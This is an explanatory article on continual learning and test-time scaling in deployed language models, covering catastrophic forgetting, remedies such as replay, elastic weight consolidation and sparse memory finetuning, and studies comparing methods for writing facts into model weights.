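# Continual learning and test-time scaling in deployed large language models

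## How a deployed language model learns and computes

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question piece by piece, working out each piece from all the text before it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on enormous collections of writing, and a model normally stops changing once it is released. Continual learning and test-time scaling are two fields of research into improving a model's performance after release. In continual learning, the model improves through a sequence of experiences while keeping its earlier abilities, and test-time scaling raises accuracy by using more computation on each answer.

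Continual learning and test-time scaling both have practical motives. *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) points out that much of the information that would make a released model more useful appears only once people are using it, as when a user provides a fact or correction that was not in the training data. Some questions need no new facts, only more computation than a quick reply allows.

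### Tokens, weights and training

Language models operate on tokens, which are chunks of text usually longer than a letter and shorter than a word, though a common word like "the" is a token by itself. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Given any text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In Krishnamurthy's toy example with a three-token vocabulary, the probabilities after "The dog chased" are 0.66 for "cat", 0.24 for "ball" and 0.10 for "car". The program picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again.

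The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them, in a large model) that scale and combine signals as they pass through the network. The weights start out random, and training corrects them in small steps. Suppose the next word in a training text really was "cat". The loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction was, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to "cat". At 0.66 the loss is about 0.42; at 0.10 it would have been 2.3. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. One gradient update then reads:

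new weights = old weights − η × gradient

where η, the learning rate, is a small number. Every weight shifts a little in the direction that makes "cat" likelier. The rule contains no term for any other text that the model handled earlier, and that omission is where forgetting starts.

Pre-training repeats this update over roughly 1 to 20 trillion tokens of text, by Krishnamurthy's figures. The resulting model has broad knowledge of language and facts but is poor at following instructions. Fine-tuning improves this by training the model further on a much smaller dataset, often instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more probable. The score can come from a second model trained on people's rankings of answers, or from a program that checks a sum or runs code.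 When the scores come from human preferences, developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because losing old abilities is a concern even before release. Krishnamurthy likens this penalty to an elastic band.

### What stays fixed after release

When training ends, the developer saves the weights as a checkpoint and deploys it. Running the checkpoint to answer questions is called inference, and it does not change the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Chatbots that appear to remember their users rely on software that keeps notes in a separate database and gives the model the relevant ones to read.

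Everything the model processes at once has to fit into its context window, which holds a limited number of tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 accepts up to 1 million tokens and produces up to 128,000, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Its knowledge stops at May 2026, so any later information has to be supplied in the context window. Once a conversation outgrows the window, the model no longer processes the earliest tokens. People sometimes call this forgetting too, but the weights have not changed, and putting the text back restores the information.

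Each generated token takes a full pass through the network. The program stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, but the model still has to compare each new token with the stored ones, so each token takes more computation as the text grows. Users mostly see this computation as a price per token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's strongest generally available model. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts the median for comparable models at $2 and $10. Input is cheaper partly because the network can process a whole prompt in parallel but has to generate output one token at a time.

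### Three ways to improve a released model

If a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, it can update its customer-service model's answers by training the model on the new policy, which changes its weights, or by including the policy in every prompt. It can also let the model compute longer before answering. Longer computation won't reveal a policy the model has never seen, but it may well help the model apply the policy to a complicated case, such as a customer who bought five things on three dates and returned two of them.

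Changing the text a model reads relies on in-context learning, the ability of a model with fixed weights to adapt to its prompt. In Krishnamurthy's example, the prompt contains the pairs 2 → 4, 3 → 9 and 5 → 25, followed by 7. The model answers 49, having inferred the rule from the examples alone. This kind of change can't damage the weights, and deleting the text undoes it.

The model doesn't retain what it learns this way. It must process the text again on every request, and the text takes up room in the context window. Song (2026), in *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models*, gives this as the reason for storing some memories in weights. At the prices above, a handbook of 100,000 tokens costs 80 cents each time the model reads it. Anthropic's discount for text its servers have recently processed and stored lowers that to 2 cents, so cost alone doesn't settle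 whether to use weights instead. Selection is a harder problem for a system in long use, because its history will eventually exceed any window, and something has to decide which parts to keep before anyone knows which will matter.

### Forgetting in a model with two weights

Changing the weights makes a lesson permanent, but it can damage what the model already knew. This can happen even in a model with only two weights, whose output is w1·x1 + w2·x2 for inputs x1 and x2. Task A has the input (1,1) and the target 2, and the weights (1,1) solve it. Task B has the input (1,0) and the target 3.

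The model now trains on task B alone. It outputs 1, which is 2 too low. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the error times the input, or (−2, 0). Its second entry is zero because x2 is zero, so w2 doesn't change. With a learning rate of 0.5, w1 goes from 1 to 2, then 2.5, then 2.75, and approaches 3. Each step brings the output on B closer to its target but moves the output on A further from 2, first to 3, then 3.5, then 3.75.

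| Weights | Output on A (target 2) | Output on B (target 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1), after training on A | 2 | 1 |
| (3,1), after further training on B alone | 4 | 3 |
| (3,−1) | 2 | 3 |

The weights (3,−1) in the last row solve both tasks, so the model could have learned both. It lost A only because it was trained on the tasks one after the other. Alternating between them would have taught it both. If each step moves to the nearest weights that solve the current task, the weights go from (1,1) to (3,1), (2,0), (3,0), (2.5,−0.5) and (3,−0.5), and continue towards (3,−1).

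Training in sequence does not always harm the earlier task. If task B had been the input (1,−1) with target 4, training on it alone would have raised w1 and lowered w2 by equal amounts. The weights would have moved from (1,1) to (3,−1), and the output on A would have stayed at 2 throughout. Training on a new task does harm when it changes a combination of weights that the old task depends on. Krishnamurthy argues that this is usually what happens in a large network, because the same weights contribute to many skills and the gradient for new data almost always has some component along directions that mattered for old data.

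Plasticity is the ability to learn new things, and stability is the ability to retain old ones. Freezing w1 at 1 would make the little model perfectly stable on task A, but it could then never learn task B. With both weights free, it learns B and forgets A. The damage in this model grows smoothly with the size of the weight change, but in real networks it can be abrupt. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes "weight cliffs", where even a small change to the weights ruins earlier learning.

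The term goes back to *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* (1989), in which McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums that involve adding one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9. Once it knew them all, they trained it on the sums that involve adding two. Within five rounds of the new training, its score on the old sums dropped from 100% to 20%. After ten rounds it was 1%, and by round 15 it was zero. Researchers already knew that new learning disturbs old learning in such networks, but they had tended to think the effect was mild. People forget too, but they did so gradually in the memory experiments that McCloskey and Cohen used for comparison. French describes later work in which some networks that had apparently lost everything could relearn the old material very quickly, while others could not. In the networks that could, part of the old material must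 have survived in the weights.

### The costly remedy

The standard remedy is to train on all the old and new data together, as the alternating schedule does in the two-weight example. When an update harms an old skill, other updates then repair it. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining on everything as prohibitively expensive for frequent updates of a large model. For example, if the original training text ran to 10 trillion tokens, adding a manual of one million tokens this way would mean processing ten million old tokens for each new one.

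Outsiders often can't retrain a model on a mixture of old and new data because developers tend not to release their pre-training data, as Kumar (2025) notes in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*. Some methods take less compute than full retraining. They replay a sample of the old data or restrict which weights may change, and developers can also continue from an existing checkpoint instead of starting again from random weights. Even so, Krishnamurthy says that providers update deployed models centrally, every few weeks or months, rather than after each conversation.

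Researchers disagree about how hard the remaining problem is. Transformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calling the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying there is some evidence that it is easier than it seems. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who has cofounded a company to build continually learning agents, considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Even if forgetting were solved in the laboratory, it would be harder to rule out in a deployed model. An experimenter who trains a model on two tasks can retest the first, but no complete list exists of the tasks that millions of users give a deployed model, so nobody can check after every update that all of its abilities and safe behaviour have survived.

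### A short answer and a long one

Test-time compute is the computation spent on answering a query, as opposed to training. A model asked for 17 + 25 may reply "42". If asked to work step by step, the same model with the same weights may write "17 + 25 = (10 + 20) + (7 + 5) = 30 + 12 = 42". If each number and symbol counts as one token, the short answer takes one pass through the network and the long one takes 21. Reasoning written out before a final answer is called a chain of thought. It can help because a single pass has a fixed number of layers and so can do only a limited amount of work. Once the model has written "30 + 12", later passes can use it, and the remaining sum is easier than the original.

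Current models do much of this without a special request. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude models answer a simple factual question directly but reason at length about a multistep problem, and developers can shift the balance by setting one of several effort levels. The customer pays for the reasoning as output. In one sample bill on that page, thinking used 312 of the 348 output tokens and the reply used 36. At $40 per million tokens, the whole output costs 1.4 cents, compared with 0.14 cents for the reply alone. The delay can be a bigger nuisance than the cost. Artificial Analysis measured nearly four minutes before Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort level, produced the first token of its answer.

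Nobody can say in advance how much computation a question needs. Anthropic's developer guide *Effort* warns that the top effort setting often brings only a small gain over the one below, and tells developers to measure the effect on their own tasks. Longer reasoning can also go wrong. Every token depends on the ones before it, and Krishnamurthy argues that an early error tends to carry forward because nothing in the calculation corrects it. A deployed system therefore has to determine when to stop and whether its result is reliable, usually without a correct answer to check against.

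## Writing twenty facts into one model in sequence

A deployed model that learns by changing its weights goes through many updates, each altering weights that earlier updates have already changed. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) reproduced this by writing twenty invented facts, one after another, into a model from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family. One of the facts is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when its temperature falls below −10 °C. No such metal exists, so the model can't have read about it beforehand.

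The main experiment used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. For each fact, the researchers trained a new LoRA adapter and merged it into the model before starting on the next fact. An adapter is a small set of added weights, and the original weights stay fixed while it is trained. The researchers compared two kinds of training text, repeated statements and varied examples. The repeated statements gave the same sentence many times in two fixed formats. The varied examples were 24 different texts about the fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, small scenarios in which the fact has a consequence, and contrasts with what people normally believe.

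The model then faced questions that had not appeared in training. They came in five types.

| Type | Example | Answer required |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How does Zorvathine change between solid and liquid? | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What does it do at temperatures under −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How would you turn a solid piece into liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Could a Zorvathine flask hold liquid nitrogen? | No, the cold would melt it |
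| Counterfactual | How does its response to cold differ from a normal metal's? | It melts |

Other language models gave each answer two grades, one strict and one lenient. To pass the strict grade, an answer had to reach the conclusion the question asked for. An answer could also pass the lenient grade by stating the relevant fact without using it. For example, a reply to the flask question could pass by saying only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. On the lenient grade, the untrained model scored 4% without the fact in its prompt and 91% with it.

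After a single write, models trained on repeated statements scored 26 to 28 points higher on lenient grading than on strict grading. They could often recite a fact that they couldn't apply. Training on varied examples cut this gap to 3 or 4 points. Eight times as much training on the repeated sentence did not consistently improve results on the harder questions. But training on 24 different recall and paraphrase prompts shrank the gap to 5.4 points, even though none of them showed the fact in use.

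### After the twentieth write

After writing the twentieth fact, the researchers tested the model on the first nineteen. They graded strictly and left out the counterfactual questions.

| Training used for every fact | Correct answers about facts 1–19 |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 27% |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 31% |
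| Varied examples | 46% |

In the distillation conditions, the model learns from a copy of itself that has the fact in its prompt. The learner sees only the question and trains to match the copy's probabilities for each next token. In off-policy distillation, the copy writes the answers beforehand. In on-policy distillation, the learner writes the answers and the copy supplies its probabilities at each position. On-policy training probably disturbs the model less. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Forward KL weights each disagreement by the copy's probabilities, and reverse KL weights it by the learner's.

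On a second set of invented facts, repeated statements scored 2.9% and varied examples scored 36.8%. The advantage of varied text therefore seems reliable, but even the best method lost more than half of the earlier answers within twenty lessons.

### Later lessons decide what survives

A model might retain a fact because it learned the fact well or because later training did little to damage it. To separate these explanations, O'Neill and colleagues wrote one original fact into a model and then ten later ones, choosing the training text for the original fact and the later facts independently. They repeated this with 24 original facts and three random seeds. The percentages show how often the model still passed a strict test of the original fact.

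| Original fact | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Switching the later facts to varied examples raised retention of the original fact by 37.6 points on average. Making the same switch for the original fact lowered its retention by 2.4 points, a difference small enough to be chance, so teaching a fact thoroughly did not detectably protect it from later training.

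It is less clear why varied examples spare old facts. Part of the reason may be that 24 training steps on varied texts change the weights less than 24 steps on one repeated sentence. The researchers did not hold the size of the update constant.

### Lost answers and surviving traces

A model can fail every question about a fact while its weights still carry a trace of it. O'Neill and colleagues looked for such traces by measuring the log-probability the model gave to one standard sentence stating each fact. In 54 cases from the repeated-statement runs, the model could answer no questions about a fact correctly after the twentieth write. Yet in these cases the sentence kept a median 69% of the log-probability it had gained over the original model just after the fact was written. Of the 327 wrong answers, 225 contained material from a fact written later. Later facts seem to have displaced the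 old ones in the model's answers without erasing them from its weights.

This recalls the older networks that French described, some of which relearned apparently lost material very quickly. But the evidence here is indirect, because a higher probability for one sentence doesn't show that anyone could get the model to use the fact again. The surviving gain might also come partly from the model becoming more likely to produce odd statements of this kind in general. Teaching the model twenty facts with varied examples also lowered its accuracy on 100 unrelated questions about mathematics, general knowledge and following formats from 81.0% to 62.3%. The damaged model could still use a fact given in its prompt, and with the relevant fact put back there, it answered 77.4% of the application and composition questions.

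Training over a fact is a poor way to delete it, because a model can stop producing the fact while still storing it. O'Neill and colleagues cite work by Holmov and colleagues, who reversed more than 70% of a set of edits by masking fewer than 10% of the edited weights.

### Replaying old material

Chen and colleagues sort the remedies for forgetting into three main types: replaying old data, penalising changes to weights that matter for old skills, and using separate weights for new material. All three can solve the two-weight example. In that example, training on task B alone moved the weights from (1,1) to (3,1) and ruined performance on task A, although (3,−1) solves both tasks.

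Replay mixes old material into the new training data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted defence against forgetting, and reports Kotha and Liang's finding that replaying general text can also help with the new task, making that task's data up to 2.06 times as efficient. However, replay requires storing old data, raises privacy concerns when that data came from users, and takes more work as the model learns more.

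Developers who lack the original training text may be able to have the model write a substitute. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model from Meta only the marker that opens a text. It produced the beginnings of a medical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program, much like the documents in its pre-training data. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while penalising any change in its next-token probabilities on this self-generated text. This almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary training on text from another model's training data caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because that text was also new to the model.

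Replay can't increase a model's capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model of 6 million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight, which nearly exhausted its capacity. The model could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, while a similar model trained on 20 tokens per weight had room for both. This matters for released products because developers often train small models on very large amounts of text to keep running costs low.

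### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no old data once the old task is over. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare it to tying each weight to its old value with a spring, and making the spring stiffer for weights that matter more. Training on task B then minimises

loss = loss on B + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

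Here wᵢ* is the weight's value after task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The importance Fᵢ comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix and measures how strongly the model's output probabilities on task A respond to that weight.

In the two-weight example, task A has the input (1,1), so its output responds equally to both weights and each has importance 1. With λ = 1, the total loss is

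½(w1 − 3)² + ½(w1 − 1)² + ½(w2 − 1)²

Nothing moves w2 from 1, while w1 settles halfway between 3 and 1, so the weights end at (2,1). There the output on A is 3 instead of 2 and the output on B is 2 instead of 3, so each is off by 1. Changing λ only moves error from one task to the other, and the two errors always add up to 2.

The springs fail here because they act on each weight separately. Task A depends only on the sum of the two weights, so w1 could rise freely if w2 fell by the same amount. A penalty that includes this interaction would read

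½(w1 − 3)² + ½((w1 − 1) + (w2 − 1))²

and both terms are zero at (3,−1). In this linear model, penalising changes in the output on A, as Marek and colleagues do with replayed text, gives exactly the same formula. Replay therefore captures the interaction without anyone having to calculate it.

The full matrix is too large to calculate for a large network. It has one entry for every pair of weights, or 16 quintillion entries for a model with 4 billion weights. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018) uses the Kronecker-factored approximation, which keeps interactions between weights in the same layer and drops the rest. *Kronecker Factorization for Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting in Large-scale Medical Entity Linking* (2021) shows that a layer with p inputs and q outputs then needs p² + q² numbers instead of p²q². With 1,000 inputs and 1,000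 outputs, that is two million numbers instead of a trillion.

Recent evidence suggests that accounting for interactions between weights helps. Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, blocked the parts of an update that would most disturb old behaviour. The Kronecker version of their method, which models some of these interactions, performed better than the diagonal version, which ignores them, while blocking less. Neither version needed to remove more than 1% of the update.

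Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the diagonal version of EWC on networks that learned ten Atari games in turn, scoring human-level play or better as 1 point per game. Ordinary training never got the total above 1, because learning each new game ruined performance on the last. With EWC the networks learned several games, though they still fell short of ten separately trained ones. They also found that adding noise to weights the method rated as irrelevant hurt performance, so the method had underestimated those weights' importance. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) traces such underestimates to vanishing gradients. When a network is already nearly certain of an answer, small changes to its weights barely change the probabilities, so the weights look unimportant even though a larger change can flip the answer.

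### Confining updates to separate weights

The remaining family of methods tries to learn new tasks without disturbing what the model learned from old ones. *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes O-LoRA, which adds a new adapter for each task and penalises overlap between the input directions it responds to and those of earlier adapters. In the two-weight example, the direction at right angles to task A's input is (1,−1). An update confined to that direction moves the weights straight from (1,1) to (3,−1).

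O-LoRA averaged 75.8% accuracy on a standard sequence of text-classification tasks. Separate adapters without O-LoRA's penalty averaged 66.4%, replay 57.8%, EWC 50.3%, and ordinary sequential training of all weights 28.5%. Training on all the tasks together gave 80.0%.

The advantage did not carry over to invented facts. Strict accuracy on application and composition questions about earlier facts was 46.7% when O'Neill and colleagues added the O-LoRA penalty, 44.4% without it, and 45.6% for adapters merged in the usual way. Over three runs, these differences are too small to count as an improvement.

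The penalty did lower the overlap between adapters, from 0.0076 to 0.0029 on a scale from 0 (fully separate) to 1 (identical). But the overlap was already tiny, about what random directions would give in a model of this width, so the penalty had little to remove. Separate input directions also don't guarantee separate effects, because all twenty adapters stay active for every question. A question about Zorvathine can activate adapters trained on other facts.

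Sparse memory fine-tuning separates lessons more finely. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced part of one layer in a model of 1.3 billion weights with a table of a million memory slots. Each token looks up only a few of them. Training every slot that a new fact touched still caused severe forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore ranked the slots by

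(share of lookups in this batch) × log((N + 1)/(n + 1))

where N is the number of batches of ordinary text they used for comparison, here 1,000, and n is how many of those batches used the slot. A slot that turned up in all 1,000 scores zero, however often the new fact uses it. One that turned up in nine has its share multiplied by 4.6. Only the 500 highest-ranked slots changed at each step.

They taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact, and measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Scores there fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory. These are relative losses, and the comparison models started at only about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap is still wide, and sparse memory learned the new facts at least as well as the other methods.

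The method requires a model with memory slots. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added them to an existing Qwen model with half a billion weights. This damaged the model, and they repaired it by training the new slots on general instructions. The model then learned trivia with little forgetting. Both groups tested small models on factual questions, so their results don't show whether the method would work for a skill such as programming, which may not be stored in a few hundred slots.

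### Constraints that hold while answers vanish

Several of these methods protect a proxy for old behaviour, such as a set of weights or directions, but the model can lose the behaviour even when the proxy is preserved. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (Ma, Liu et al., 2026) demonstrated this with gradient projection, which removes any part of an update that would raise the loss on a sample of old examples, judging by the gradient of that loss. All 8,192 updates in one set of experiments satisfied this constraint, but the Mistral models in those experiments kept only about 4% of the old answers they had previously given correctly.

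Ma and colleagues split the change in old loss at each update into four parts, and the constraint controls only one of them. The other three arise because the sample of old examples may not match the behaviour that matters, because the stored gradient goes out of date as the weights change, and because a gradient gives the slope at a single point while an update moves the weights a finite distance.

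A small example shows how the old loss can rise even when every step satisfies the constraint. Suppose the old loss is half the squared distance from the point (0,0), and training starts at (1,0), where the loss is 0.5. The stored gradient points along the first axis, so a step of 0.5 along the second axis satisfies the constraint, but it raises the loss to 0.625. A second such step, still at right angles to the stored gradient, raises the loss to 1, double its starting value.

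Retention also depends on details of the training procedure. Most developers use an optimiser called Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients. On one test, the model kept 98% of its old answers when the researchers applied the constraint before this rescaling, but only 7% when they applied it afterwards. Even with the constraint applied first, retention fell to 30% early in training before recovering. On separate sets of old questions, the same method kept only 55%, compared with 74% for replay.

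In another comparison, one Mistral model learned to classify news, then judge the sentiment of film reviews, then extract information in a fixed format. Just after it learned each task, its accuracy was 82% to 86% on news and 93% to 95% on sentiment. Its accuracy after all three tasks, averaged over two runs, was as follows.

| Method | News | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.5% | 78.1% |
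| EWC on the adapter | 53.9% | 78.1% |
| CLoRA | 50.0% | 91.4% |
| OPLoRA | 74.2% | 70.3% |
| Replay (10% old examples) | 81.3% | 92.2% |

CLoRA and OPLoRA both restrict the directions that an adapter may use. OPLoRA kept its protected directions intact to within rounding error, but those directions came from the original model, before it had learned to classify news. Replay did better because it recomputes the loss on old examples at the current weights. But when Ma and colleagues taught a model only information extraction, replay left 75% of one group of old answers exactly right, compared with 98% for ordinary fine-tuning.

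### Less forgetting in ordinary post-training

Companies routinely put their models through several rounds of post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training, and the models don't collapse. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) measured how much models forget in such rounds. They compared models before and after a training stage, using nearly 30 such pairs and close to 100 groups of questions.

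They tracked individual answers because a model that forgets ten answers and gains ten others keeps the same average score. They also corrected for lucky guesses. If a model gets 20 of 100 four-option questions wrong, it has probably guessed about 7 others correctly, and some of those will later become errors even if the model has forgotten nothing.

By this measure, most stages caused low to moderate forgetting, where moderate means 10% to 20% of questions. After instruction tuning, models forgot the most on questions about culture and general knowledge, and they improved in mathematics. Larger models usually forgot less. The exceptions included OpenCodeReasoner models, which had trained on a narrow range of programming problems and forgot a lot. Some of the apparent forgetting was again lost behaviour, as when a model specialised in code put its answer to a factual question inside a program.

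The two groups also differ on whether merging helps. Harmon and colleagues averaged the weights from before and after a training stage, and found that this did not reliably reduce forgetting. Wu and colleagues had better results with a related method, in which they learned an update on an earlier checkpoint, scaled it down and added it to the finished model. They argue that this works better because post-training makes a model route more kinds of input through its existing skills, so fine-tuning the finished model alters those skills more. Harmon and colleagues suspect that their checkpoints had drifted too far apart to average well.

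The results differ from those of the twenty-facts study largely because the training data and the tests were different. O'Neill and colleagues trained on one fact at a time, mostly facts that contradicted what the model had already learned, and then tested facts it had been trained on for only a few steps. An ordinary post-training stage mixes thousands of examples or more, and Harmon and colleagues tested knowledge from pre-training, which had probably appeared in the training data many times in different words.

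The results are closer on general ability. Accuracy fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after twenty varied-example writes, so at least 18.7% of the answers went from right to wrong. That is near the top of the moderate range, although the questions were different. Writing twenty facts may therefore have caused about as much forgetting as a whole stage of post-training. A company that wrote each user's correction into the weights as it arrived would be updating its model in the same way as the twenty-facts experiment. Collecting corrections and training on them in large, mixed batches would be closer to the ordinary pipelines.

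## Eight ways of updating a model, compared on the same tasks

O'Neill and colleagues compared ways of training facts into a model's weights. A developer can also improve the prompt without changing the weights, or let the model attempt a task and reinforce whatever works. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how research on continual learning has spread from weight changes to prompts, memory and learning during use. Researchers usually test each kind of method on its own benchmarks, so it is hard to tell whether a prompt editor would beat a training algorithm at the same task.

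*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere, tests eight methods on the same sequences of tasks. In three of its four settings, all eight methods start from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, with its long reasoning mode turned off.

### What each method changes

GEPA and ACE change only the prompt. In *GEPA* (2025), a language model reads records of trial runs, works out in ordinary language what went wrong and proposes changes to the prompt. GEPA tests the new prompts and combines lessons from the strongest ones. ACE maintains a written playbook of advice and adds, keeps or drops one entry at a time, which helps stop the playbook from shrinking into a vague summary.

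Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains all the weights to reproduce example answers. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) also trains all the weights, but by distillation from a teacher, which is another copy of the same model.

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times (eight, in this study). Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, write the training signal for answer i, called its advantage, as

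Aᵢ = rᵢ − (mean score of the group)

where rᵢ is the answer's score. If two of the eight answers are right and score 1, each of them has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer has −0.25. Training makes every token of the right answers more probable and every token of the wrong ones less so. If all eight answers fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The Berkeley version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

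Two methods are called SDPO. Hübotter and colleagues use the name for self-distillation policy optimisation, in which a copy of the model reassesses each token of an attempt after seeing feedback on it, such as an error message. The Berkeley paper cites this work but describes its own SDPO as "sequential DPO", which trains the model to prefer its high-scoring attempts to its low-scoring ones. Its SDPO results therefore don't test self-distillation policy optimisation.

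Cartridges and In-place TTT compress context. Cartridges replaces a long text with a much shorter trained block, 2,048 tokens long, of the intermediate results that a model stores for earlier tokens. It trains the block on 8,192 questions and answers that the model writes about the text, and keeps the model's weights fixed. In-place TTT adjusts some of the weights while the model reads an input and resets them before the next one. The researchers also trained the starting weights for In-place TTT between stages.

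### Backward and forward transfer

After each stage, the researchers tested the model on every task, including those it had not trained on yet. Let R(i, j) be the accuracy on task j after stage i, with stage 0 as the base model. For K tasks, the two measures of transfer are

backward transfer = average of R(K, k) − R(k, k) over tasks 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k) over tasks 2 to K

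Backward transfer is the final score on a task minus the score just after the model trained on it, so a negative number means forgetting. Forward transfer measures how much training on earlier tasks helped with a task the model had not yet trained on.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 20 |
| After stage 1 | 80 | 30 |
| After stage 2 | 60 | 75 |

Backward transfer is 60 − 80 = −20, and forward transfer is 30 − 20 = +10. Neither calculation uses the 75. A method that changed nothing would score zero on both measures, so its backward transfer would look better than this model's, even though this model improved greatly on both tasks. The transfer figures are therefore meaningful only alongside the accuracies.

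### Three unrelated tasks

In the first setting, the model learned to call software tools, then to answer numerical questions about company finances, then to answer multiple-choice questions in biology. Each stage had 500 training examples.

GEPA raised accuracy on the finance questions by almost 40 points during the finance stage. After the biology stage, that accuracy had fallen almost to the base model's level. ACE also lost its gains at this point, though it was slightly more stable. Restoring the finance prompt would recover the lost performance. But the test allowed only one prompt for all three tasks, and a system with several prompts would have to choose the right one for each request.

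Some of the loss may come from formatting. The finance test requires a number in a box, and the biology test requires a letter between answer tags. A correct answer in the wrong format scores zero, so a prompt tuned for biology could sharply lower the finance score without making the model worse at arithmetic.

SDFT was the only method to finish at or above the base model's level on all three tasks. The Berkeley SDPO also finished above the base model on finance and biology, and both methods stayed at about 55% to 60% on tool use. Cartridges and In-place TTT mostly stayed flat or declined. The tool-use test had only 50 questions, so a score of 55% has a standard error of about 7 points. GEPA's swing on the 128 finance questions is far too large to be due to chance, but small differences between the other methods could be due to chance.

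### Replacing outdated facts

When a shop changes its refund policy, a model that still uses the old one gives customers the wrong answer. The Berkeley researchers call this failure to replace an outdated fact "catastrophic memorizing". To test for it, they compared copies of Wikipedia from 20 November 2025 and the first days of December, January and February. Each of the three stages supplied 500 facts that had changed between two copies. They also tested 50 facts that had stayed the same, such as where a person died, to see whether the updates impaired the model's recall of them.

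They scored answers by their overlap with the correct words. If P is the share of the model's words that match and R is the share of the correct words that it produced, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer is "Buenos Aires" and the model answers "the city of Buenos Aires", the scorer drops "the" and computes a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. This gives an F1 of 0.67, which counted as correct because the threshold was 0.5.

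GEPA did best on changed facts, scoring 0.18 in the first stage and 0.24 in the third, on a scale where 1 means every answer is correct. But its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GEPA was optimised only on changed facts, so its reward did not penalise edits that worsened answers about unchanged ones. GRPO beat the base model on changed facts by 1.6 points on average, and by 6.2 in its best stage, without a matching loss on unchanged facts. Cartridges averaged 0.8 points below the base model.

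SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The researchers say this happened because its teacher, the model from the previous stage, pulls the new model towards outdated answers. That could explain why SDFT failed to learn the changed facts, but that teacher should have preserved the unchanged ones.

A cleaner version of the test suggests instead that the data caused most of the damage to unchanged facts. Many Wikipedia edits only reorder a list or reformat a name, so the researchers kept only the kinds of fact that can change, used a language model to remove cosmetic edits, and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. SDFT no longer harmed unchanged facts, but it and SFT still learned almost none of the changes. GRPO and the Berkeley SDPO scored about 0.22 on changed facts in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the base model. Catastrophic memorizing therefore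 persisted after the clean-up.

Even the low scores on changed facts are hard to interpret. The description of the original test lists 500 changed facts for training and another 50 for testing at each stage. If the two sets don't overlap, a model trained on the 500 wasn't given the answers to the 50, so its failure to produce them is weak evidence of whether it can replace a fact. GEPA may have had an advantage here because its optimiser used scores on the validation set.

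### Weak signals in financial filings

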